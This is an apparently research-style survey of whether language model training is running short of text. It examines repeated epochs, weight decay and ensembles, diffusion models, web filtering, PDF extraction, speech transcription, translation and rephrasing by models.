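The extent of this effect is disputed. *Phi-4*, a post about Microsoft's model, points out that the model matches OpenAI's GPT-4o on some difficult tests with only 14 billion parameters, and credits synthetic data. Its author first claimed that developers would struggle to train the next leading model without access to a leading model from 2024. After an objection, the author weakened this to a claim that developers would need more and more text from the previous generation of models, which could include freely available ones. The weaker claim is more plausible, but it implies a smaller advantage for the developer of the best model.

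The new data must also improve a model more than the same computation would if spent another way, such as on a larger model or further passes over human text. Generating a token takes about a third of the computation needed to train a model of the same size on it. If one text in ten passes the check, each surviving token takes more than three times as much computation to produce as to train on once. Reusing the surviving text to train several models would spread that computation across them.

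In *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026), each model selected the next model's training set from data that pairs images and text, and each new model improved on the last. But the paper warns that training several models just to get a better filter takes a lot of compute, which could instead be used to train one model for longer on all the data. It recommends having a single model update its selection of data as it trains.

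Finally, the gain has to persist over many generations. harsimony expected returns to accelerate at first and then level off as the stories reached the limit of what the filter could distinguish. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* warns that when one model both writes and judges, repeated rounds may amplify its biases. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) argues that a relatively small amount of fresh human data can stabilize training even when most of the data comes from earlier models. But stable training doesn't necessarily produce better models, which the argument requires.

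OpenAI produced about 80% of the training data for the third version of Whisper, its speech recognition model, by having the second version transcribe recordings. The recordings were of human speech, so the third version could still learn something from them that the second had missed. Models that each trained only on text invented by the previous one would have no such source of new information.

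## The view that training can do without more text

A third view is that developers can keep improving models on roughly the text they already have. Tom Davidson makes the general case in the Forethought article that distinguishes shortages of quantity, quality and coverage. Forecasts of very fast AI progress extrapolate past improvements in training software. Davidson points out that these improvements let developers reach the same capability with less computation and less data, so they do not depend on a growing supply of text. The research behind them does not depend on one either, because researchers can run any number of experiments on the same dataset.

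The argument concerns the quantity of data, and Davidson still expects gaps in coverage to cause delays. Davidson also accepts that much of the measured progress may come from better data, as *Pretraining progress is mostly data* found in small training runs, and is unsure how much the data efficiency of language models has improved. These concessions are serious because a method can reduce the computation needed for training without reducing the text needed. For example, a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token, such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, needs less arithmetic per token but may need just as many tokens. Researchers get more direct evidence from experiments that hold the text fixed and try to make models learn more from it.

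### What repeated text is worth

The simplest way to manage with less text is to train on it more than once. One full pass over a dataset is an epoch, and until 2023 developers trained most large language models for only one. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, tested repetition in more than 400 training runs, with models of 10 million to 9 billion parameters and up to 1,500 epochs. In one comparison, they trained two models with 8.7 billion parameters each, one for a single epoch on 178 billion tokens and the other for four epochs on 44 billion. The second model's loss on new text was only 0.5% higher.

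They summarized the results in a formula for effective data, the amount of fresh text that would train a model equally well. If U is the number of unique tokens and R the number of repetitions (epochs minus one), the effective data D′ is:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

The constant R* sets how quickly repeated text loses its value, and the fit put it at about 15, so each repetition is worth about one-fifteenth less than the one before. Four epochs are worth 3.7 times the original text, 16 epochs 10.5 times and 40 epochs 14.9 times. No amount of repetition can make a dataset worth more than 16 times its size.

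These experiments are evidence against a strong version of Liu and Gore's claim that the number of training steps, rather than the amount of text, limits pretraining. When Muennighoff and colleagues compared runs of equal length, those with less unique text always ended with a higher loss, though the difference was negligible up to about four epochs. Repeating text also eases the shortage less than it might seem to, because Villalobos and colleagues already included repetition in their forecast.

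The formula leaves out overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training text and gets worse at predicting new text. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured this damage by comparing each repeated run with a run on the same number of fresh tokens. The extra loss grew almost in proportion to

z = R × N / U

where N is the number of parameters. Doubling the model without adding text doubles z, so a larger model should make fewer passes over the same text. With 1 billion unique tokens, a model with 127 million parameters reached its lowest loss after about 15 epochs, and one with 2 billion parameters after fewer than four. When Chai and Xiong gave larger models proportionally more web text, the best number stayed at about four. A developer who has run out of text and wants a larger model is in the first situation, so repetition becomes less useful as the shortage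 gets worse.

Overtraining, by contrast, lets a model repeat its data more times before the repeats lose much of their value. Repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones after four or five epochs when training used up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs at 300 tokens per parameter. Extending this trend to DeepSeek-V4-Pro gives about 13 epochs based on the parameters it uses for each token, or about six based on all its parameters. Both figures are guesses, since the trend comes from models with at most 361 million parameters.

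The order of the repeats matters too. When Chai and Xiong replayed each part of the dataset many times in a row, the loss rose by up to 0.46 bits per byte (a unit that does not depend on the tokenizer). By their formula, four well-spaced epochs at about 20 tokens per parameter would raise the loss by only 0.01. Repeated computer code also lost its value sooner than repeated prose.

Small experiments may underestimate what repetition can do. In *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More*, Yan, Wen and colleagues (2025) proved that in linear regression, a much simpler kind of model, the number of useful epochs grows with the logarithm of the dataset's size. They saw a similar pattern in language models trained on up to 200 billion repeated tokens. This growth is slow, and going from 1 billion to 10 trillion examples would raise the number of useful epochs by less than half. The proof also assumes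 that the size of the training adjustments stays constant. Developers usually shrink them as training goes on, and the analysis then gives a fixed limit on useful epochs.

Some developers already train for well over four epochs. According to *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026), Microsoft reported gains from up to 12 epochs on synthetic data when it trained Phi-4.

### Using computation in place of text

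Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how good a model could get with a fixed amount of text and unlimited computation. They trained every model on the same 200 million tokens of web text. The standard recipe soon failed, because models overfitted if they had too many parameters or trained for too many epochs. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even with the best number of epochs for each.

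Much stronger weight decay solved this problem. Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step, so a parameter stays large only if training keeps reinforcing it. Roughly speaking, patterns that recur in many passages get this reinforcement, while a detail from a single passage fades before the model sees it again. The best setting for the largest models was 3.2, about 30 times the usual 0.1. Loss then fell steadily as models grew, even at 140 times the compute-optimal size for that much text. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve to these losses and estimated that an infinitely large model would reach a loss of 3.43.

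Averaging the predictions of several models trained separately from different random starting points, known as an ensemble, did better still. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each beat the 3.43 predicted for a single model of unlimited size. Kim and colleagues cite a theoretical explanation. A passage often contains several clues to the next token, any one of which is usually enough. A single model tends to learn only one of them, but separately trained models tend to learn different ones, so their average uses more of the evidence. Members of a large ensemble worked best with less weight decay and more epochs than the best single model, so each was more overfitted by itself.

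The paper's main figure, a 5.17-fold saving in data, is for an ideal case. Kim and colleagues extrapolated to an ensemble of infinitely many, infinitely large models and got a loss of 3.17. They estimated that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text, or just over 1 billion tokens, to match it. The best ensemble they trained, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, gave a 3.75-fold saving, and a single model of that size with strong weight decay gave a 2.09-fold saving. The standard recipe could also repeat its text, so these savings are in addition to those from repetition. Training sets have grown by a factor of 2.4 a year, and at that rate a fivefold saving would postpone a shortage by slightly less than two years.

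The compute needed to run an ensemble is easier to avoid than the compute needed to train it. Kim and colleagues had eight models of 300 million parameters each generate text, then trained a single model of that size on a mixture of this text and the original. The single model kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage. But applying the full method to the whole web is far beyond current budgets. At the same ratio of parameters to text, the web's roughly 100 trillion usable tokens would need a model with 700 trillion parameters. Training it for eight epochs would take about 3 × 10^30 operations, about 7,000 times as many as Grok 4's training run.

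Training on small collections of excellent text is more practical. Kim and colleagues continued training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 4 billion tokens from a mathematics dataset of 73 billion. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, against 39.2% for a single model trained on the whole dataset. Kim and colleagues describe this as a 17.5-fold saving in data, but part of the gain came from updating the model after smaller batches of text, which by itself raised the score from 30.6% to 34.5%. The model trained on the whole dataset was trained without this change.

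Later work trained ensembles with less computation. In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.8 billion parameters on 100 million tokens and saved a copy every two epochs. After each save they made the training adjustments large again so that the next copy would differ, and they trained later copies partly on the predictions of the copy before. This method needed about 56 epochs to match a conventional ensemble trained for 256. Their longest run, with 960 epochs, reached a 12.9-fold saving in data. That figure is not comparable with 5.17 because it is measured against a different recipe, nanochat, against which the conventional ensemble already gave a tenfold saving.

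### How much depends on the comparison

Some researchers propose using diffusion language models instead of ordinary, or autoregressive, ones. An autoregressive model predicts each token from the ones before it. A diffusion model learns to restore tokens that the training program has hidden at random, using the text on both sides. The program hides different tokens in each epoch, so the model has a new task each time it sees the same page.

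In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025), Ni, Liu and colleagues trained a diffusion model with 1.7 billion parameters for 150 epochs on 10 billion unique tokens of Python code, or about 1.5 trillion tokens in total. It overtook an autoregressive model trained with matching settings. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) reached a similar conclusion. The advantage depends on repeating the data. In a companion paper, *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025), Ni, Liu and colleagues report that diffusion models need two to five times as much data as autoregressive ones in a single pass. They predict from more than 21,000 training runs that a diffusion model with 10 billion parameters could train on 1 trillion tokens for about 1,100 epochs before it got worse.

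Critics object that the autoregressive models in these comparisons had too little protection against overfitting. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) attributes most of the advantage to randomly hiding tokens, and reports that autoregressive models trained with weight decay and similar measures match or beat diffusion models. Ni and colleagues had found that adding noise to autoregressive models narrowed the gap but did not close it.

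In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with strong weight decay, using models with 257 million parameters trained on 100 million tokens. At the usual weight decay, the diffusion model had a loss of 3.60 and the autoregressive model 3.88. With strong weight decay, these fell to 3.48 and 3.42. The diffusion figures are upper bounds on the true loss, so the small reversal does not show that autoregressive models are better, but most of the original gap disappeared.

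Hiding tokens still helped a little. Xu and colleagues trained autoregressive models with strong weight decay on both the original text and copies with some tokens hidden. They estimate that this was worth about 1.3 times as much unique text. The largest gain on any test was on yes-or-no questions, where the score rose from 45% to 55%, but this is weak evidence because guessing gets about 50%. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, combined hidden tokens with other exercises, such as predicting text from right to left or predicting tokens further ahead. They report that such exercises reduce overfitting and can keep training productive for hundreds of epochs.

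Xu and colleagues also proposed a new scaling law for fixed text:

L = E + (A/N^r + B/U^(r/(1+a)))^(a/r)

N and E mean the same as in the 2022 law, but U counts only unique tokens. The outer exponent links the two penalties, much as in Videau and colleagues' correction, so extra text helps a large model more than a small one. The constant r sets how sharply the scarcer of the two resources limits the result. When fitted to runs on up to 300 million tokens, the law predicted losses at 400 million with a typical error of 0.006, compared with 0.031 for the 2022 formula.

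The fitted law should not be extrapolated much further. For an infinitely large model and 100 trillion tokens, it gives a loss of about 0.84, half of what Hoffmann and colleagues estimated for a perfect predictor. Differences in text and tokenizers are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

A related idea is to train a model first on artificial patterns that contain no human writing. In this stage, called pre-pretraining, the model might learn to match nested brackets or predict how a grid of cells changes under a hidden rule. Researchers hope it will learn general skills, such as tracking connections between distant parts of a sequence, and then need less text to learn language.

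In *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) found that pre-pretraining on artificial patterns never lowered the loss more than using the same computation to train on human text. With 100 million tokens available, repeating them worked better than every artificial curriculum. With 50 billion tokens and a model of 881 million parameters, pre-pretraining gave no benefit. It helped at 50 and 100 million tokens when the researchers added it without cutting the training on human text, but this gain disappeared by 1 billion tokens. The models also lost their skill at the artificial patterns soon after they moved on to ordinary text.

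Stern and colleagues reproduced an earlier result in which pre-pretraining on the grids lowered perplexity by 5.4%. Changing the random values at which training starts then lowered the perplexity of the model without pre-pretraining by 9.0% and left no difference between the models with and without it. As with diffusion models, a better-tuned standard recipe removed most of the apparent saving. The same could happen to other reported savings, though those from weight decay already come from improving the standard recipe.

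### What researchers have tested at larger scale

| Finding | Largest model, parameters | Most unique text, tokens | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four epochs nearly match fresh text | 8.7 billion | 44 billion | Muennighoff and colleagues |
| Four epochs remain about best when model and text grow together | 1.2 billion | 3 billion | Chai and Xiong |
| Weight decay and ensembles save text | 1.4 billion per member | 1.6 billion | Kim and colleagues |
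| Repeatedly saved copies make ensembles cheaper | 1.8 billion | 100 million | Mandal and colleagues |
| Hiding tokens adds to strong weight decay | 1.4 billion | 400 million | Xu and colleagues |
| Diffusion models overtake autoregressive ones | 1.7 billion | 10 billion | Ni and colleagues |
| Pre-pretraining does not repay its computation | 881 million | 50 billion | Stern and colleagues |

Qwen3's training set was about 800 times as large as the unique text in Muennighoff and colleagues' four-epoch run and more than 20,000 times the most that Kim and colleagues used. Moderate repetition has the best support at large scale. Besides Phi-4, the evidence includes Galactica, a 120-billion-parameter model. Its developers trained it for 4.25 epochs and saw its loss fall throughout. But they did not train a matching model on fresh text, so the run shows that repetition did no harm and doesn't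 show how much it helped.

The larger data savings rest on extrapolation. Kim and colleagues found savings of more than fivefold at all four dataset sizes they tested, from 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens, and their fitted curves imply that the savings stay about the same for larger datasets. They call these curves noisy, and each point on them is itself an extrapolation to models and ensembles that nobody has trained.

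### The comparison with people

The usual evidence that AI could learn from much less data is that people do. In Davidson's view, people prove that some algorithm can learn this efficiently. Davidson estimates that current models learn from 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person ever processes. Stern and colleagues treat 50 to 100 million tokens as comparable to the amount of language a person may learn from, and Qwen3's training set was 360,000 times the larger figure.

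A count of tokens leaves out much of what people learn from, though, including what they see and the results of their own actions. People also inherit brains shaped by evolution, which could count as earlier training. Davidson draws a more hopeful lesson from evolution. It shaped human learning for hunting on the savanna, yet the same way of learning works for string theory. This suggests that people inherit a general method of learning, which researchers might be able to match, rather than knowledge of each subject.

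People and models also learn different things. A model trained on trillions of tokens can write in dozens of languages and recall more facts than any person, so the ratio exaggerates how much less efficiently it learns the same material. But models trained on about as much text as a person encounters remain weak. After 960 epochs on 100 million tokens, Mandal and colleagues' ensemble correctly answered 49% of a set of easy school science questions, most of which had four options. The comparison also depends on which kind of learning one counts. Davidson notes that models learn far more efficiently from material in a prompt than in training, although less flexibly than people and over shorter periods.

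### What would settle the question

To test the data savings from weight decay and ensembles, a developer could use them to train on several hundred billion tokens of good text, then compare the results with ordinary training on five times as much fresh text. Both methods would need equally careful tuning, and the test should measure performance on tasks as well as loss. If the saving remained fivefold, Kim and colleagues' extrapolation would look sound. If the saving shrank to twofold, it would delay a shortage by less than ten months with demand growing at its historical rate.

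A large lab could test the prediction for diffusion models. Training a 10-billion-parameter model for 1,100 epochs on 1 trillion tokens would take about 7 × 10^25 operations, roughly an eighth of the total used to train Grok 4.

Neither test would show whether data efficiency can keep improving as fast as demand for text grows. Researchers could find out by measuring how much text the best training method from each year needs to reach the same performance with the same amount of computation. The Slowrun benchmark, which Mandal and colleagues used, partly does this by ranking methods on a fixed 100 million tokens. But it does not limit computation, so a better score may only mean that a method used more of it. If the text required fell by more than half each year, at a scale close to that of the largest models, better methods could offset the growth in demand without any new text.

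## How much more text better models recover from existing material

Better training methods get more out of the text developers already have. Better models could also supply more text from existing material by picking good pages out of the web, reading scanned documents, transcribing speech and translating. How much this adds depends on how much material is left to recover and whether existing models already recover most of it.

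### How a model's ratings filter the web

Most public training datasets start from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that goes back to 2007. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, extracted the text of everything the archive had collected before 2023 and got 240 trillion tokens. Much of this is menus, advertisements, spam and repeated text. A strong language model can judge whether a page is worth training on, but having it read everything takes a lot of computation. A model with 70 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10^24 operations to read 15 trillion tokens, a fifth of what DeepSeek used to pretrain V4-Pro. Developers therefore have the strong model rate a small sample of pages, then train a program that needs much less computation to predict its ratings.

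In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) built FineWeb-Edu by filtering FineWeb, 15 trillion tokens of English web text that they had already cleaned with hand-written rules. They had Meta's Llama 3 70B score 460,000 random pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, adding up points for separate criteria. The instructions emphasized grade-school and middle-school knowledge to keep the model from favoring highly technical pages. The researchers then used an embedding model to turn each page into a list of numbers representing its content, and fitted a linear regression to predict the score from those numbers. Running this predictor on all of FineWeb took 6,000 GPU hours. They kept the pages with a predicted score of at least 3, which left 1.3 trillion tokens.

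A model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 350 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, scored 37% on MMLU and 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions. The same model trained on the same amount of ordinary FineWeb text scored 33% on MMLU and 46% on ARC.

Li and colleagues used fastText, a classifier that needs even less computation and scores a page by its words and word pairs. They trained it to distinguish random web pages from two kinds of good text: instructions paired with answers, and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. After removing spam and duplicates, they kept the highest-scoring tenth of the documents, which came to 3.8 trillion tokens. A 7-billion-parameter model trained mostly on this text scored 64% on MMLU. Meta's Llama 3 8B took 6.6 times as much computation to train and scored 66%.

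Researchers had largely relied on intuition to choose good examples for training classifiers. In *Ultra-FineWeb*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested candidate examples before using them. They took a model that was almost fully trained, trained it a little longer on a mixture containing 30% candidate text, and checked whether its scores rose. Each test took 110 hours of GPU time, compared with 1,200 for training a new model. They then trained a fastText classifier on the examples that had helped and used it to cut FineWeb to about 1 trillion tokens. Models trained on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb averaged 42.3% on nine English benchmarks, compared with 44.6% for FineWeb-Edu and 45.9% for the new selection.

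### Whether a stronger rater would find more

In *Judging Quality Across Languages*, Ali, Brack and colleagues (2025) tested how good a language model has to be to rate text well. They had people rate 511 pages for educational value, translated the pages into 35 languages, and compared the models' rankings with the human one. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters did much worse than the rest. The best raters had 24, 27 and 70 billion parameters, and the largest had no clear advantage. Small classifiers trained on these models' ratings ranked the pages slightly better than the models did.

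In the same experiments, a filter based on the ratings kept 4.8% more tokens in 13 languages than the hand-written rules it replaced, and models trained on the filtered text scored 4.3% better. This adds a small amount of text to the supply, and models available in early 2025 were enough to get it.

Closer agreement with people may not be the right goal. Li and colleagues found that human judgments of quality were of limited use in identifying good training data. They also compared filters by training models on the filtered text and averaging their scores on 22 tests, scaled so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect model 100. Models scored 27.5 with text cleaned by rules alone, 28.6 when a language model was asked about each page, and 30.2 when fastText, a simple classifier, selected the text. The examples used to train the classifier mattered more than its sophistication. In larger runs,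 using Wikipedia as the example of good text lowered the score from 41.0 to 35.7.

Wang and colleagues tried to improve their classifier by retraining it on its own selections. The second version raised the average from 44.8% to 45.9%, but the third lowered it to 45.7%. Keeping only pages that several classifiers selected raised it to 46.3% but discarded more text.

Existing filters make mistakes that a better rater might correct. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) reports that rewriting a page in Wikipedia's style can change the score FineWeb-Edu's classifier gives it. On pages where the score changed most, people's ratings were 0.77 points lower on average than those Llama 3.1 70B gave with the same instructions. The average error over all pages is probably smaller, because the researchers picked pages that the classifier had scored inconsistently.

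Filters can also underrepresent whole subjects. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) found that Li and colleagues' classifier probably discards too many pages related to programming. Adding code pages chosen by a method that favors variety gave the best results overall. A stronger rater might recover such pages, but asking an existing model to look for them might also work.

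### What strict filtering costs

FineWeb-Edu's filter leaves 1.3 trillion tokens at its minimum score of 3 and, according to *GneissWeb* (2025), 5.4 trillion at a minimum of 2. A developer training on 15 trillion tokens would need 11.5 passes over the stricter selection or 2.8 over the looser one. By Muennighoff and colleagues' formula for repeated text, these runs would be equivalent to training on about 11 trillion and 14.5 trillion fresh tokens. The stricter selection is better only if its quality makes up for having nearly a quarter less effective data.

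At modest computing budgets, repeated training on a strictly filtered dataset often works better than a single pass over a larger one. Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, found that up to ten passes over a strictly filtered dataset can beat one pass over a dataset ten times as large, provided that developers adjust the training method. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) found much the same for German. Models kept improving well beyond four passes over the strictest selection, and a model that began on more varied text never quite caught up.

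Larger compute budgets favor looser filters. In one experiment in *Introspective X Training* (2026), researchers sorted text into quality tiers and trained models on it for up to eight epochs. Beyond about 10^21 operations, models trained only on the top tier got worse. Models trained on every tier, with each text labeled with a model's rating of its quality, did better throughout.

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested whether developers need to filter data at all. They made five filtered versions of a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl.

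| Filter | What it keeps | Share of tokens kept |
|---|---|---|
| English | Pages that a classifier identifies as English | 28.2% |
| Repetition | Pages with few repeated lines, paragraphs or phrases | 45.3% |
| Common words | Pages with at least two uses of words such as "the" and "of" | 50.4% |
| RefinedWeb | Pages that pass these and similar rules | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline | RefinedWeb pages that also pass deduplication and Li and colleagues' classifier | 2.1% |

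The researchers trained models of different sizes on each version until training stopped helping or their budget ran out. For a model with 15 million parameters, training on the unfiltered text seemed unlikely ever to work as well as training on most of the five filtered versions. For models with 330 million parameters or more, it eventually worked better than training on any of them.

Adding nonsense pages, with their words in random order, made small models worse but, with enough training, improved larger ones. Mohri and colleagues suggest that a model can still learn from a shuffled page that words like "France" and "Paris" are related, because they appear together. They expect false statements that look like good text to do more damage. To see how common these are, they had a language model examine web pages related to exam questions in four subjects. At least ten times as many pages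 supported the right answer as contradicted it.

The advantage of unfiltered text takes more passes to appear in larger datasets. Before unfiltered text beat RefinedWeb, a 1-billion-parameter model needed about one pass over 670 million tokens, three over 2 billion and ten over 10 billion. Larger models needed fewer passes. Extrapolating from these results, Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on all 240 trillion tokens of the crawl would beat training on the RefinedWeb selection at around 10^30 operations, about 2,000 times the computation used for Grok 4.

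If this is right, larger models can recover discarded text without any improvement in filters. Villalobos and colleagues counted roughly a fifth of the indexed web as usable. Using all of it would multiply the stock by five, enough to cover about 22 months of growth in demand. But the gain would come too late to prevent the shortage they forecast, because they expected the stock to run out when training runs reached 5 × 10^28 operations, a twentieth of the computation at which unfiltered text is predicted to outperform filtered text. The prediction also extrapolates far beyond the experiments of Mohri and colleagues, who trained on at most 10 billion unique tokens. They did not test models that use only some of their parameters for each token, as many of the largest now do.

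### How much past progress came from better data

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026), Patel and Han measured how much several years of work on public datasets had improved models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published recipe for building and training a model and one public dataset. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and the datasets from OpenWebText (about 9 billion tokens from pages Reddit users had linked to) to Ultra-FineWeb. They trained models using combinations of these on budgets of 10^17 to 10^19 operations, choosing the best model size for each, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions.

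The reduction in computation from a new dataset is the computation a model needs to reach a given score with the old dataset divided by the computation it needs with the new one. At 10^19 operations, better data reduced the computation needed 12.0-fold, or 1.51-fold a year, and better model recipes reduced it 3.7-fold, or 1.24-fold a year.

Patel and Han also trained all 49 combinations of recipe and dataset at about 3 × 10^18 operations. A statistical model in which each recipe and each dataset adds a fixed amount to the score explained 88% of the variation, so a better dataset helped old and new recipes by similar amounts. If the savings from better recipes and better datasets were fully independent, they would multiply to about 44-fold. But comparing the 2019 recipe and dataset directly with those of 2025 gave 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. The separate savings may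 overlap, or the measurements may be too noisy to multiply.

Better models don't account for the whole 12-fold saving, because the newer datasets also drew on larger crawls and better software. In Li and colleagues' experiments, replacing the text that Common Crawl supplies with text extracted from web pages by a better conventional program raised the score from 20.7 to 24.1. That gain of 3.4 points is larger than the 2.7 points from adding their classifier to text cleaned by rules.

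Patel and Han doubt that data matters as much for the largest models. Mediocre text takes up scarce capacity in a small model, while a large one can absorb it and still learn what is useful. They also point out that leading developers overtrain their models, by as much as a hundredfold, so a strict filter would force them to repeat the remaining text dozens of times. And they think better model recipes have been valuable mainly for making very large training runs possible. Small experiments can't show that benefit, and the largest budget in these experiments was a fifty-millionth of Grok 4's.

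The benchmarks also favor some datasets over others. The Pile, a 2020 collection that includes scientific papers, code and legal opinions, did worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because the tests mostly reward familiarity with English web prose. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* agrees that most progress in training software might come from better data, but adds that much of the measured gain might come from a few model changes that matter more at larger scale. Patel and Han's experiments were too small to rule that out.

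### Scanned pages and PDFs

Filtering can only select from text that developers have already extracted. A PDF may store its text out of order or only as an image of the page, so developers left most PDFs out of web datasets. Hugging Face's *FinePDFs* (2025) says that after making two versions of FineWeb, the company had "effectively exhausted" the ordinary web pages in Common Crawl. It then turned to the PDFs in the same archive. The resulting dataset has 475 million documents in 1,733 languages and about 3 trillion tokens, according to InfoQ's *Hugging Face Releases FinePDFs* (2025).

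The text recovered from PDFs is a fifth of the size of FineWeb, but only about 3% of the roughly 100 trillion usable tokens on the indexed web. Demand is growing by a factor of 2.4 a year, so a 3% increase in supply delays a shortage by less than two weeks. PDFs may do more to improve the quality and coverage of training data, since they include many long reports and research papers.

Poznanski and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter model to read PDFs with only 260,000 sample pages. Its main advantage over stronger models is price. They put the cost of using OpenAI's GPT-4o at more than $6,240 per million pages, over 30 times the cost of using their model. Reading a trillion tokens would cost about $10 million with GPT-4o, compared with $300,000 with theirs. A leading lab could afford either, but cost limits public projects. Hugging Face's team found vision models better but very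 expensive, so it used cheaper software for part of the collection.

Developers could recover more text from PDFs if reading them became cheaper, even without more capable models. Stronger models should still help with handwriting, poor scans and complicated tables. *olmOCR 2* (2025) describes a successor to the 7-billion-parameter olmOCR model. The new model was trained partly with unit tests, small programs that check whether specific parts of a page came out correctly. But to add large amounts of text, developers would need new documents, such as printed books that they buy and scan.

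### Speech

Even large collections of recorded speech contain relatively little text. At 150 words a minute, a million hours of speech is 150 × 60 × 1,000,000, or 9 billion words. At 0.8 words per token, that is about 11 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of a 15-trillion-token dataset. Filling such a dataset would take 1.3 billion hours of speech, equal to about two-thirds of the hours of video on YouTube in 2022, a total that includes music, silence and repeated material.

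A better speech recognizer can't recover more words than people spoke. If an existing model gets 90% of the words right, a perfect one would add at most a ninth to the correct text. Even if those words are unusually valuable, they would not change the total much. The 2022 version of Whisper could already recover most of the text from clear recordings.

People say far more than developers can obtain. *Whisper's Wild Implications* estimates that phone calls in the United Kingdom would yield about 425 billion tokens a year, at 0.8 words per token, even if only 1% of the material were usable. But these conversations are private, and better models do not give developers access to them.

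### Translation

Translation can provide more text in a language that has too little, though it adds no new facts. Ultra-FineWeb contains about 1 trillion tokens of English and 120 billion of Chinese, so translating the English part would increase the Chinese part roughly ninefold. Reading a trillion tokens and writing another trillion with a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 10^23 operations, or 1% of the compute used to pretrain DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

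Translating other languages into English does less to enlarge the total. By Mohri and colleagues' measure, about 72% of the tokens in Common Crawl are outside its English portion, which would be some 170 trillion before quality filtering. Translating these pages would add less new training data than that, because a multilingual model can already learn from the originals.

Translation can require a stronger model in one direction than in the other. Ali and colleagues note that language models often understand languages in which they can't reliably write coherent text. Such a model could translate from Maltese into English before it could translate well into Maltese, which is what would relieve a shortage of Maltese text. Further improvements in models could therefore recover more text through translation than through transcribing clear speech. But a model has to learn to write a language before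 it can produce good training text in it, and it may need much of the scarce text to do so.

Ali and colleagues' own translations needed checking. They used the translation service DeepL where they could and GPT-4o for 13 other languages. They then discarded GPT-4o translations that were in the wrong language and removed introductory remarks that GPT-4o had added.

### How to measure what stronger models add

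To test filtering, researchers could have models of very different strengths rate the same pages with the same instructions, train a classifier on each set of ratings, and use each classifier to select the same number of tokens. Training large models on these selections would show whether better raters still help beyond the 24 to 70 billion parameters that Ali and colleagues tested. The researchers could then measure how much text the best filter recovers by loosening it until its selection trains models no better than the old filter's did, and counting the extra tokens it keeps. The tests should cover programming and smaller languages, where current filters seem to lose the most.

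Repeating Patel and Han's comparison at 10^22 operations or more would show whether the savings from better data shrink as they suspect. If the savings did shrink, improved filtering would be a poor guide to how far better models can relieve a data shortage for leading labs.

For a similar comparison with PDFs and recordings, a developer could convert the same material with a cheap model and with the strongest one available, then train a new model on each version. If the two new models performed equally well, further improvements in reading and transcription would add little. For translation, a developer could train one model on translated text and another on the same amount of original writing in that language, then test both with questions about local subjects that English sources rarely cover.

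## Whether stronger models write better training text

Filtering and scanning recover text that people have already written, but a model can also write training text itself, usually by rewriting existing pages. Researchers can then test more directly whether better models enlarge the supply by giving the same pages to a weak generator (the model that writes the text) and a strong one, and comparing the students (the models trained on the results). In most tests so far, using a larger generator improves the students only up to a fairly small generator size.

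### How rephrasing works

Suppose a web page says that a lighthouse burned whale oil until 1868, when its keepers switched to paraffin because it cost a third as much. A model instructed to rewrite this as questions and answers might write "When did the keepers stop using whale oil? In 1868. Why did they switch? Paraffin was cheaper." The rewrite adds no facts, but to predict the answers, a student model has to connect each fact with a question someone might ask, which the original sentence did not require. A student that trains on both versions also trains on the same facts twice, in different words.

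In *Rephrasing the Web*, Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024) applied this method to pretraining. They had Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, rewrite pages from C4, a public web dataset, in four styles: prose simple enough for a toddler, prose like Wikipedia's, terse and difficult prose, and questions and answers. They limited each passage to 300 tokens because the model often lost information when rewriting longer ones. They trained models with up to 1.3 billion parameters on equal parts of original and rewritten text, and estimated that this made pretraining about three times as fast.

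On eight tests of general understanding, a model trained on 85 billion tokens of C4 averaged 47.4%. Doubling the web text to 170 billion tokens gave an average of 47.3%, while adding rewritten versions of the original 85 billion tokens instead raised it to 49.4%. Since doubling the web text didn't help, scores on these tests may depend mostly on familiarity with their format. Maini and colleagues attribute part of the gain to the rewritten text resembling the tests in style.

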